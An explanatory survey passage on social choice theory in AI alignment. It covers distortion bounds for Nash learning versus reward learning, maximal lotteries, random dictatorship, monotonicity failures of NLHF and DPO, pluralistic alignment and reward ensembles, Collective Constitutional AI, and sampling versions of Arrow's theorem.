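Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound exactly. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. To see why that is enough, compare a policy with average utility U against the best permitted one, with average utility U*. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is γ/4, and a straight line from its midpoint to its value at γ rises by σ(γ) − ½. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to show that

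chance of beating the best policy − ½ ≤ (γ/4)U − (σ(γ) − ½)U*

For Nash learning the left side is at least 0, so U*/U is at most (γ/4)/(σ(γ) − ½), which equals D.

Reward learning does worse. With no limit on how far the policy may drift from the original model, this method returns the Borda winner. The proof of its upper bound has to use the inequality twice, which gives D². The table shows the resulting values.

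| γ | Minimum for every method, attained by Nash learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

Distortion grows with γ because people who almost always choose what they prefer reveal little about how much they prefer it. Noise in their choices therefore helps. For example, the Borda count has infinite distortion in the older theory, which assumes that voters never err.

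Limiting drift makes reward learning's worst case far worse, while Nash learning keeps the bound D relative to the best policy within the limit. In an example with three responses, most people value c at 1, a at 1/γ and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all comparisons include c, so the fitted rewards for a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. Both rarely do, but the minority's votes put b slightly ahead of a. If the original model almost never gives c, the drift limit prevents training from making c likely, and training moves nearly all the probability to b. Choosing a instead would have given about eight times as much average utility with γ at 5 and a minority of 2.5%, and about 500 times as much with γ at 10 and a minority of one person in 5,000.

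This requires a developer to collect comparisons involving a response the model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward learning can be when the compared responses come from the model itself. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare is lost through training in practice.

The results without a drift limit also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two anonymous models, ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. The top-ranked model could therefore give its users much less utility on average than a lower-ranked one.

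### Asking for more

Asking people the same question twice can separate the divided population from the uniform one, just as it can separate error from disagreement. If errors are independent, 28.8% of the divided population would choose y both times, compared with 23.0% of the uniform one. In practice people remember their answers, so a developer would have to ask about different pairs and assume some connection between those pairs.

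Halpern and colleagues survey results of this kind. When utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how many people hold each set of weights. A developer could then pursue goals other than total utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's utilities together favours the first response, which everyone finds acceptable. One comparison per person isn't enough to make this choice, because an indifferent population and a bitterly, evenly divided one would both split 50 to 50.

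In some models, asking people to pick the best of three responses also reveals nearly everything about the distribution of utilities. Response times may help too, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. But an annotator may also be slow because the responses are long.

### Exaggeration and the missing unit

A developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but this gives them a reason to exaggerate. In the example with Ann and Bob, x wins by 9 to 8. If Bob, who prefers y, reports 6 for it instead of 4, y wins by 10 to 9. Strategic voting with rankings often requires knowing how others will vote, but anyone scoring two options can see that extreme scores help the one they prefer. Paid annotators may have little reason to exaggerate, but organised groups of users might.

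Even when people answer honestly, their answers don't put their preferences on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues use the same γ for everyone, which assumes that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. But a careful annotator who always notices a misplaced comma may choose more consistently than a careless one who is deeply upset by a reply about grief. Under the model, the comma would then count for more than the upsetting reply.

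If an annotator's scores double from one survey to the next, they may care twice as much or may just be using bigger numbers. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) criticises Sen's framework for not distinguishing a real change in well-being from a change in the scale that measures it. The paper proposes recording the scale along with the numbers, which would help only if the developer knew what scale each annotator was using.

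The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that comparisons of welfare between people are easier to justify when welfare means something like resources than when it means private feelings. For example, a developer could compare answers to a tax question by how much money they save each user, but there is no common unit for comparing replies about grief.

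## Choosing by lottery when majorities form a cycle

Without a common unit for people's preferences, a developer can't resolve a cycle by comparing how strongly people care. But a language model outputs a probability distribution over replies, so it can give each of several replies some of the time. The developer then has to decide how often it should give each one.

### A game on majority margins

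The *margin* of one response over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. We compare two lotteries over responses by drawing a response from each and averaging the margin over many draws. A *maximal lottery* is one that no other lottery beats on average margin. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) credits the rule to Peter Fishburn (1984) and an earlier variant to Kreweras (1965).

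We can find a maximal lottery by imagining a game in which two players each name a response, and the player whose response wins the majority vote takes the margin of victory in points from the other. When majorities form a cycle, a player who always names the same response is as easy to beat as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, so a good player chooses by lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent does, and the lotteries with this property are the maximal lotteries.

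Take the profile from Mishra's paper, in which 30% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 beats response 2 by 10 percentage points, 2 beats 3 by 50, and 3 beats 1 by 40. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities in the lottery. It must break even against each response:

- against response 1: 40p₃ = 10p₂
- against response 2: 10p₁ = 50p₃
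- against response 3: 50p₂ = 40p₁

The solution is 50% for response 1, 40% for response 2 and 10% for response 3. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response 1 has the lowest Borda count, yet the lottery picks it most often. Only response 3 beats it, and choosing response 3 is risky because it loses heavily to response 2.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the lottery chooses at random only if there is no Condorcet winner, and then it chooses among at least three responses. This randomness comes from cycles and has little to do with minorities, although they present it as a way to preserve minority preferences. If there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, the lottery always gives the first.

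### What happens to Arrow's conditions

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that developers should train models to follow maximal lotteries. To test the idea, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from populations like the five voters who chose between red, green and blue, then asked it for its favourite colour. Ordinary RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time. A self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery made it answer "blue", the majority's favourite. Without green, both methods gave "blue". On a population with a cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while self-play gave each colour about a third of the time.

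The experiment confirms the theory on one-word answers, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. It adds an option, so it tests a different condition from Arrow's IIA, one that maximal lotteries satisfy only in part. Removing a response that the lottery never picks leaves the same lottery maximal. But in Mishra's example, removing response 3, which the lottery picks 10% of the time, raises the probability of response 1 from 50% to 100%.

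Arrow's independence condition holds if we apply it to the group's preferences between lotteries. Suppose the group prefers one lottery to another whenever its average margin over the other is positive. The group's preference between lotteries over responses 1 and 2 then depends only on how people rank those two responses. This rule also satisfies the Pareto condition and treats all voters alike. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, 2017) proves that it is the only rule that meets all three conditions, under certain assumptions about people's preferences.

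Like majority voting, the rule violates transitivity. But a cycle no longer prevents a choice, because there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats.

The theorem also restricts the domain. People may rank the responses in any order, but that order must determine their preferences between lotteries, with each person preferring whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better response. Someone who ranks bananas above strawberries above coconuts must be indifferent between a strawberry and a lottery with equal chances of a banana and a coconut. This excludes Ann, who was indifferent at 30% in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem. So the theorem recovers IIA by excluding differences in strength of preference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' claim that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that gets around Arrow's theorem depends on this restriction.

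### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't list every response a language model might give and solve the game directly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a way to approximate the solution. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. It doesn't score each response separately, so it can represent a cycle. The language model then plays the game against versions of itself, and training raises the probability of the responses that win. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own policy.

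As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy π close to the original model π₀. Against an opponent π′, the payoff is

chance that π beats π′ − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ × KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, and Holliday and colleagues write it in a form that makes it easy to compare with RLHF. The equilibrium multiplies the original probability of each response y by

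e^(m(y)/2τ)

and rescales the results to sum to one. Here m(y) is the average margin of y over responses drawn from π itself. RLHF multiplies by e^(βr(y)) instead, where the reward r(y) is fixed in advance. In Nash learning, a response's score depends on what else the model says, so a response that beats the model's current favourite becomes more valuable as the favourite becomes more common.

For Mishra's example, if the original model gives the three responses equally often, the equilibria are:

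| τ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| approaching 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

With a strong penalty, the model stays near its starting point and leans towards response 2, the Borda winner. It approaches the maximal lottery only when the penalty is weak. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and chose 0.008.

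Researchers have since developed many variants. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that adds a cyclic term to the usual difference in rewards and introduces that term gradually during training. This improved one small model's accuracy by 1.23 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge responses. The gain suggests that the cyclic term helps prediction, but it doesn't show that the term captures disagreement between people.

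### Random dictatorship

A simpler lottery, called *random dictatorship*, picks one voter at random and gives that person's favourite response. In Mishra's example, it chooses the three responses with probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. A minority of 49% gets its favourite 49% of the time, whereas a maximal lottery between two responses would never choose that favourite.

Random dictatorship also gives voters no reason to lie. If the rule picks your ballot, you get your stated favourite, and otherwise your ballot has no effect. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when voters can rank three or more alternatives in any order, random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that always choose an alternative everyone ranks first and never let a voter raise their expected utility by misreporting. Each voter's chance of selection must be fixed in advance. Maximal lotteries are not random dictatorships,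 so voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under them.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a developer can need only one model, rather than a separate model for each person. They assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the model answers each query by choosing between two responses. A model's *impact* is the average change in features compared with choosing by coin flip. If the model chooses the briefer response 80% of the time, and that response is 10 units briefer, its impact on that query is 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 units of brevity.

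Multiplying a model's impact by a person's weights gives that person's expected gain over coin flips. So two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if they answer particular queries differently. A single model can provably match the impact of a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes. An exact match is impossible when, for example, everyone agrees on every query, because the model would have to choose the agreed response with certainty, which it cannot do.

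They also find that RLHF has the same impact as a random dictatorship if annotators never err, each annotator labels the same share of every query, and the training queries match those in use. This is consistent with the result that reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, because their model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. Developers often push much harder towards the higher reward.

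Random dictatorship can lead to very bad outcomes. It never chooses a compromise that everyone ranks second. If one person in a thousand most wants a dangerous reply, the rule gives that reply one time in a thousand, unless the developer removes it first. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in total welfare has no upper limit, because a minority may care intensely about something that the majority only slightly opposes. Such extreme losses did not appear in their four datasets, but among 2,387 annotators who compared language model responses, the rule left some worse off than coin flips would have.

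### When support backfires

Maximal lotteries violate *monotonicity*, the intuitive condition that a response should not become less likely to be chosen when someone moves it up their ranking.

Suppose a hundred people are divided as in Mishra's example, and twenty more join them, ten who rank the responses 1, 3, 2 and ten who rank them 2, 3, 1. The added votes cancel out on every pair, so the lottery is still 50%, 40% and 10%. If five of the people who rank the responses 1, 3, 2 then move response 2 above response 3, response 2's lead over response 3 grows from 50 votes to 60, but its probability falls from 40% to about 36%. This happens because the switch weakens response 3, the only response that beats response 1, and so helps response 1, which beats response 2.

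Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning satisfies monotonicity on all profiles of rankings only if τ is at least 1/8. If annotators may give incomplete or inconsistent comparisons, τ must be at least 3/8. Munos and colleagues chose a value about 16 times smaller than 1/8. But raising τ limits how much training can change the model. At 1/8, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 3,000. The original model may be billions of times more likely to give one full-length response than another, and then no vote could make the second response more likely than the first.

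Direct preference optimization (DPO) satisfies monotonicity but fails a related pair of conditions called *involvement*, which require that adding a voter who ranks a response first does not make it less likely, and that adding one who ranks it last does not make it more likely. A probabilistic Borda rule, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(η × Borda count) for some fixed positive η, satisfies both.

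A small example shows why the two differ. Eight voters rank three responses c, b, a; one ranks them c, a, b; and one ranks them b, c, a. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts c ahead of b by 2.31. An eleventh voter then ranks them a, c, b, which puts b last and increases c's Borda lead over b from 9 points to 10. But the fitted lead shrinks to 1.84, because c has lost to a for the first time. The fit still ranks the responses in Borda order, but DPO also depends on the size of the gaps. At its usual default setting, it multiplies them by 10 before applying the exponential. If the original model is a billion times more likely to give b than c and rarely gives a, the new voter raises the probability of b from about 8% to 91%.

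Holliday and colleagues looked for such failures in the CoVal rankings, using the original response probabilities of three open-weight models. They counted a profile as sensitive if a relevant change by one voter could shift a response's probability by at least one percentage point. The table shows how many sensitive profiles had a violation of at least one percentage point, with τ set to 0.01 for Nash learning and DPO at its default setting.

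| Original model | Nash learning, monotonicity | Nash learning, involvement | DPO, involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 22 of 158 (13.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) |
| Qwen3 | 6 of 172 (3.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

None of these figures exceeds 2% when expressed as a share of all profiles. The researchers consider the rates among sensitive profiles more informative, since violations are rare overall only because one voter rarely matters. The typical violation changed a probability by 5 to 10 percentage points, but some were much larger. In one case, adding a voter who ranked a response first lowered its probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. The monotonicity violations disappeared once τ reached 0.05, well below the 1/8 that the theorem requires for all profiles.

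Nash learning also depends on the order of training, which matters for developers who train in stages. Suppose a model gives three responses equally often. Training on Condorcet's profile changes nothing, and training on one further voter then makes that voter's favourite more likely. In the reverse order, the responses are no longer equally likely when training on Condorcet's profile begins, so that training changes the model again. DPO and the probabilistic Borda rule give the same result in either order. With τ at 0.01, splitting the voters into two groups and reversing the order of training changed the result for at least 18 to 21% of all CoVal profiles. In half of these cases, at least 35% of the probability moved to different responses.

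The team then trained the models to check these predictions. With a separate adapter (a small set of added parameters) for each profile, DPO reproduced 65 of the 67 predicted involvement violations. Nash learning matched its theory less closely. Sometimes the annotators strongly favoured a response that the original model almost never gave, but training moved probability to a different one, so a developer can't assume that a model trained this way has the properties of a maximal lottery. A single adapter trained on 154 profiles together departed further from the DPO predictions. The results are therefore less certain for ordinary training, where many prompts share the same parameters.

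Holliday and colleagues don't conclude that developers should abandon either method, but they question a common argument for Nash learning. Its supporters often cite theorems showing that only maximal lotteries satisfy a list of attractive conditions. One condition is *population-consistency*, which requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when combined. Holliday and colleagues doubt that these conditions are more compelling than monotonicity, and the example with 120 voters supports their doubt.

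### Near-ties and near-duplicates

Maximal lotteries can change abruptly when a majority is narrow. In Mishra's example, suppose people gradually switch from ranking the responses 3, 1, 2 to ranking them 3, 2, 1. While response 1 still narrowly beats response 2, response 2 has a probability of about 44%. Once that majority reverses, response 2 beats both others and its probability jumps to 100%. With a few dozen annotators, chance could easily determine which of the two responses has the majority. The penalty in Nash learning smooths the jump, but less so as τ shrinks.

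Exact duplicates do not cause this problem. Adding a paraphrase of the secular reply to the three replies about grief breaks their tie under the Borda count, but the maximal lottery still chooses the religious reply a third of the time and one of the two secular versions another third of the time.

But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding an approximate duplicate of a response can change the lottery, however similar the two are. Suppose people divide evenly between a religious and a secular reply, so that any mixture of the two is maximal. If someone then adds a reworded religious reply that 50.1% of people prefer to the secular one, the secular reply must have probability zero. A change like this requires a tie or near tie. When the original lottery is unique, a sufficiently close duplicate mostly takes probability from the response it resembles.

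*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a variant that considers a set of possible margins instead of a single estimate. Adding a response that is the same as or worse than an existing one doesn't change this variant's result. The guarantee doesn't cover a near-duplicate that is slightly better, like the reworded religious reply.

### Whether people would accept chance

Two people who ask the same question about abortion or a disputed border could get opposing answers because of a random draw. Each might reasonably want a reason for the answer, but the draw gives no reason to prefer it to the others. This complaint is stronger when majorities form a cycle, because whichever response the lottery draws in Mishra's example, a majority would have preferred a particular other one. If it draws response 3, that majority is 75%.

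Language models already vary their answers at random, and people accept lotteries for jury duty and for breaking ties in some elections. But a model's reply to a moral question may sound like a considered judgment, unlike a name drawn for jury duty. Telling users that a reply is one of several, and how often the model gives each, would make the practice more honest and make it harder to present any single reply as the model's own view.

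Some of the disagreement may come from which replies are on the list. If most annotators would prefer a reply that sets out all three positions to each reply that sets out only one, adding it creates a Condorcet winner, which the maximal lottery always selects. A lottery is easier to defend when the developer has already looked for such a reply and failed to find one.

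## Pluralistic and collective alignment

Arrow's theorem applies only when a group needs a single ranking. Some researchers therefore try to serve people who disagree without ranking their views, an approach called *pluralistic alignment*. Others accept that some decisions must be collective, and they combine people's views in a way that lets anyone see who voted and how the votes were counted.

### Three forms of pluralism

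Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Later papers, such as Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, define them in similar terms:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the range of reasonable answers. A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" gets both religious and secular comfort.
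- *Steerable pluralism*: a user or operator can set the model to answer from a particular perspective, so a devout user gets the religious reply.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model's answers match the spread of views in a population. If 30% of people prefer the religious reply, the model gives it 30% of the time.

Under Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable. A group can vote yes or no on each answer separately, and majority voting between two outcomes meets all of Arrow's conditions. But if a reply has room for only three of ten reasonable views, there are 120 possible selections, and majority preferences among them can form a cycle.

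Steerable pluralism doesn't need a group ranking, because each user is a dictator, in Arrow's sense, over only the replies they receive. Distributional pluralism doesn't need one either, since a random dictatorship achieves it, though with all the drawbacks of that rule.

### Calibrated reward ensembles

A single reward model averages away the disagreement that these methods are meant to represent. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an *ensemble*, a small set of reward functions with weights that sum to one. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it.

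No single reward function can reproduce the three two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's profile, but an ensemble of three equally weighted functions can, with one function for each ranking. The ensemble is a compressed version of the profile, so it preserves the cycle, and Arrow's theorem applies again as soon as someone needs a single ranking from it.

Calibration is approximate in practice. An ensemble is ε-calibrated if the squared gap between its share and the annotators' share averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of responses. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of order 1/ε functions can achieve this, however many annotators there are. We can see why by picking k annotators at random and weighting their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers one response, the sample's share has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of k functions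 must do at least as well as the average sample, so 25 functions can bring the typical error down to 10 percentage points. By the same argument, an error of one point might take 2,500.

Developers can't build the ensemble this way, because they don't know annotators' reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with the exact shares known for every pair, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Halpern and colleagues instead approximate one by adding reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error. In their experiments, the ensembles were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function.

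The shares for pairs also don't determine which rankings people hold. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. The population then splits evenly on every pair, as it would if half ranked them b, a, c and half c, a, b. An ensemble split evenly between the last two rankings is therefore perfectly calibrated to the first population. If a developer tried to match that population's views by drawing one function from the ensemble at random and giving the reply it ranks highest, the model would answer b half the time, although nobody in the population ranks b first. Recording which annotator gave which answers would help, but the method deliberately doesn't use this information.

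A calibrated ensemble could include a reward function that most people find extreme. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a function disagrees with a random annotator on a random comparison, and call it an outlier if this rate exceeds β times that of the best available function by more than a small allowance. They prove that, for any β of at least 2, outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), so removing them need not harm calibration much. This guarantee is informative mainly where people mostly agree. If the best function disagrees with a random annotator 25% of the time, no function can disagree more than four times as often, so at β = 4 there are no outliers to remove.

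### Personalised models

Gârbacea argues that models should learn each user's preferences instead of an average. She writes that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on their pooled preferences favours directness and serves the other 40% badly. The problem grows with the number of traits. If 60% of users share the majority preference on each of three unrelated traits, such as formality, detail and style, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

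Training a separate model for every user would cost too much, so many methods instead learn a few shared reward functions and give each user their own weights on them. According to Freedman, earlier research found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Other methods describe the user's preferences in the prompt. Gârbacea reports gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

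She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because users with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. That holds only if people don't mind what answers others get from the model, the same assumption that avoids Sen's paradox. She also acknowledges that personalised models could trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or manipulate them, and she proposes limits that apply to everyone. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for similar reasons.

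### Decisions that everyone shares

Those limits require a collective decision, and so does the default reply for a new user whose preferences the model doesn't know. Personalisation also leaves out people who never use the system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) separates "shareholders", who build, use or profit from an AI system, from "stakeholders", who include anyone it affects. If a landlord's personalised assistant drafts an eviction notice, the tenant is a stakeholder whose preferences the model never learned.

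*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about organisations. An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm others if the operator's goals conflict with theirs, so making each system more faithful to its operator would not prevent this harm. One of the paper's examples is a trading bot that obeys the letter of financial regulations while exploiting gaps in them.

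Arrow's theorem applies to shared limits if there are at least three options and people can rank them in any order. The second condition may fail when the options can be ordered by strictness, such as a model refusing a kind of request, answering with a warning or answering freely. If preferences over these options are single-peaked, majority voting produces no cycle. Limits that differ in several ways, such as who may ask, what the model may reveal and whether it keeps a record, have no such natural order.

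Kazeev and Phan would fix the most important limits on models rather than put them to a vote. They want every model to aim for competence while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and they allow pluralism only in choices that respect these constraints. Their reason is that people often reward answers that flatter them or confirm their mistakes. Where bribery is normal, a model that learned local preferences might help users arrange bribes.

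A fixed floor of this kind violates the Pareto condition, because the model would have to tell the truth even if every annotator preferred a comforting falsehood. That may be right, but the disagreement then shifts to what the floor should contain. Kazeev and Phan concede that the constraints can conflict, for example when a law requires a model to leave out true information. They also accept that how strictly developers enforce honesty will depend partly on what users tolerate.

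Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) take a stronger position in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They write that fair alignment of a single system to several stakeholders is "impossible as such", citing a 2026 manuscript by two of them, *Unified AI Alignment Is Impossible*. They make an exception for cases in which every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it, because no paradox like Sen's can then arise. If their argument rests on Sen's theorem, then, like Mishra's, it shows only that conflict arises for some sets of preferences.

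Their experiments put nine leading models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant where a leak begins but the operator's instructions are to wait for legal review. Rewording a scenario without changing any relevant fact shifted how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. In practice, then, a group could agree on a fair policy and the model could still apply it under one wording of a scenario and not under another.

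### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a language model. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults took part through Polis, a website where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

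Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two. The researchers ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree. (Polis also makes a small adjustment for groups with few votes, which the example below leaves out.)

| | Agree in a group of 60 | Agree in a group of 40 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
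| Statement 1 | 54 (90%) | 12 (30%) | 66 | 0.27 |
| Statement 2 | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) | 60 | 0.36 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but statement 2 ranks higher because both groups support it. A large group therefore can't impose a principle that a smaller group rejects.

The rule gives up IIA to achieve this. Its scores can't form a cycle, and no participant is a dictator, but the groups depend on how people voted on every statement. If people had voted differently on other statements, Polis might have formed two groups of 50, each with 33 supporters of statement 1 and 30 of statement 2. Statement 1 would then have led by 0.44 to 0.36, although nobody had changed their vote on either. Counting agreements would avoid this and would meet Arrow's conditions, if those were restated for agree-or-disagree votes, but it would also let a large majority outvote a small group every time.

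Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own constitution. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two models performed about equally on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. These results suggest that using public input doesn't have to make a model less capable, but they don't show whether the participants would prefer the model trained on their principles.

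### OpenAI's project and voting by simulated juries

In a 2025 survey, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank particular responses rather than judge general principles. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI revised some parts where they differed, but declined other changes that the rankings suggested.

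The later CoVal project in effect used the Borda count, so it also gives up IIA. Unanimity rarely determined even a coarse ranking of the responses. Figures from Holliday and colleagues imply that only 79 of the 1,399 CoVal profiles (about 6%) allow the four responses to be divided into a better and a worse set with no annotator dissenting.

Freedman proposes holding a vote each time a model answers. The system generates varied candidate replies, a "jury" of personalised reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the developer estimates weights for new jurors and keeps the shared reward functions. Instant runoff also violates IIA, but Freedman uses it because adding a near-copy of a reply doesn't change the result, which is useful when a language model writes the candidates. In tests with simulated annotators meant to represent the values of the sixteenth,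 twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing either the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change which reply won.

### Voting on linked principles

Voting on principles one at a time can produce a set that no model can follow. Suppose people consider three principles for questions on which there are five major viewpoints:

- Cover all five viewpoints.
- Give at least 50 words to every viewpoint covered.
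- Keep the reply under 200 words.

A reply can satisfy any two of these principles but not all three. If a third of voters support each possible pair, every voter is consistent, but each principle wins two thirds of the vote, so the majority adopts a set that no reply can satisfy. The linked judgements of accuracy and safety failed in the same way.

A higher threshold helps. If m principles can't all hold together, every consistent voter must reject at least one of them, so at least 1/m of the voters must reject the same principle. Requiring more than two-thirds support prevents conflicts among three principles, but preventing conflicts among ten requires more than 90%. This argument assumes that each voter is consistent, but participants in the Anthropic experiment each voted on only a small fraction of the statements, so they had little opportunity to notice conflicts.

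Training can proceed even if the set of principles is inconsistent. In Anthropic's original form of Constitutional AI, a model judges each pair of responses by one randomly chosen principle, and a reward model then learns from all these judgments. In the idealized setting of the Borda theorem, this procedure ranks responses by Borda count, with the principles as voters. The public votes on which principles to include, but nobody votes on this second aggregation rule, which determines how conflicts between them are resolved. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues likewise point out that someone must still use discretion to resolve such conflicts.

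### Sampling people and issues

Any consultation covers only some of the people and issues that matter. Qiu models both as random samples. Each data point is one person's ranking of the possible outcomes of one issue. Given a list of these rankings, a rule chooses a *candidate* from a fixed set. Each candidate contains a ranking for every issue. For a language model, the candidates are the policies that training can produce.

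If every issue has two outcomes, we can score a candidate by the share of votes it agrees with. Qiu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population, provided the number of sampled votes is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant. V, the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, is the largest number of issues on which the candidates include every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the set of candidates is. A more flexible set requires a larger sample of votes, because one of its candidates is more likely to fit the sample by chance.

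The majority rule picks the candidate with the highest score in the sample. That candidate's population score is at most 2ε below the best candidate's, because its sample score may be up to ε too high and the best candidate's up to ε too low. If ε is 1% and the best candidate agrees with 70% of the population's votes, the chosen candidate agrees with at least 68%. For a large neural network, however, V may be so big that the bound requires more votes than any developer could collect. The bound also assumes that the sample is random, and paid annotators are not a random sample of everyone a model affects.

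Qiu's version of Arrow's theorem applies to issues with three or more outcomes. Suppose first that every combination of rankings is a candidate. Then no rule can meet the following three conditions for every population, where "almost certainly" means that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the sample grows:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y on some issue, the rule almost certainly doesn't return a candidate that ranks y above x there.
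- *IIA*: if two populations differ on only one issue, and the same share prefers x to y on that issue in both, the rule almost certainly orders x and y the same way in both.
- *Convergence*: unless the population splits exactly evenly between x and y, the rule almost certainly settles on one particular order of the two.

Qiu doesn't need to assume that there is no dictator, because the sample doesn't record who gave which ranking. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks and gives everyone in a block the same ranking. No two alternatives can tie, so by convergence the rule settles on a definite result as the sample grows. It then behaves like an ordinary rule with one voter per block that satisfies Pareto and IIA, so by Arrow's theorem one block must be a dictator. But the blocks are the same size and the sample doesn't identify them, so no block can have special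 power.

A second theorem covers linked issues, where the ordinary Pareto condition can be impossible to satisfy. For example, everyone might want one answer on one issue and a different answer on another, while every candidate gives the same answer on both. Qiu therefore applies the condition only to two candidates that are identical except that they swap x and y on one issue.

Whether the impossibility holds then depends on which swaps are possible. On each issue, an arrow runs from outcome x to outcome y if swapping them in any candidate that ranks y above x gives another permitted candidate. If the arrows on any issue form a cycle through three or more outcomes, no rule can meet the conditions, with IIA and convergence now applied only to pairs with arrows in both directions.

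In Qiu's example, a jury must not punish someone who stole $5,000 more harshly than someone who stole $50,000. For the smaller theft, moving a lighter sentence above a heavier one never breaks this constraint, but the opposite move can. The arrows therefore run only from lighter to heavier sentences and form no cycle. A separate fraud case with no constraints has arrows both ways between every pair of sentences, which is enough for the impossibility to hold. A suitable rule can therefore exist only if the links between issues restrict every issue. Even then, one may not exist, because Qiu shows only that some sets of candidates without such cycles allow one.

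### The quantitative theorems in alignment research

Qiu's proof and the arguments of Mishra and Gârbacea all rely on the exact version of Arrow's theorem. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues covers the Borda theorem, near-duplicates, unanimity, distortion and maximal lotteries, but its main discussion doesn't use the quantitative theorems of Kalai, Mossel or Keller.

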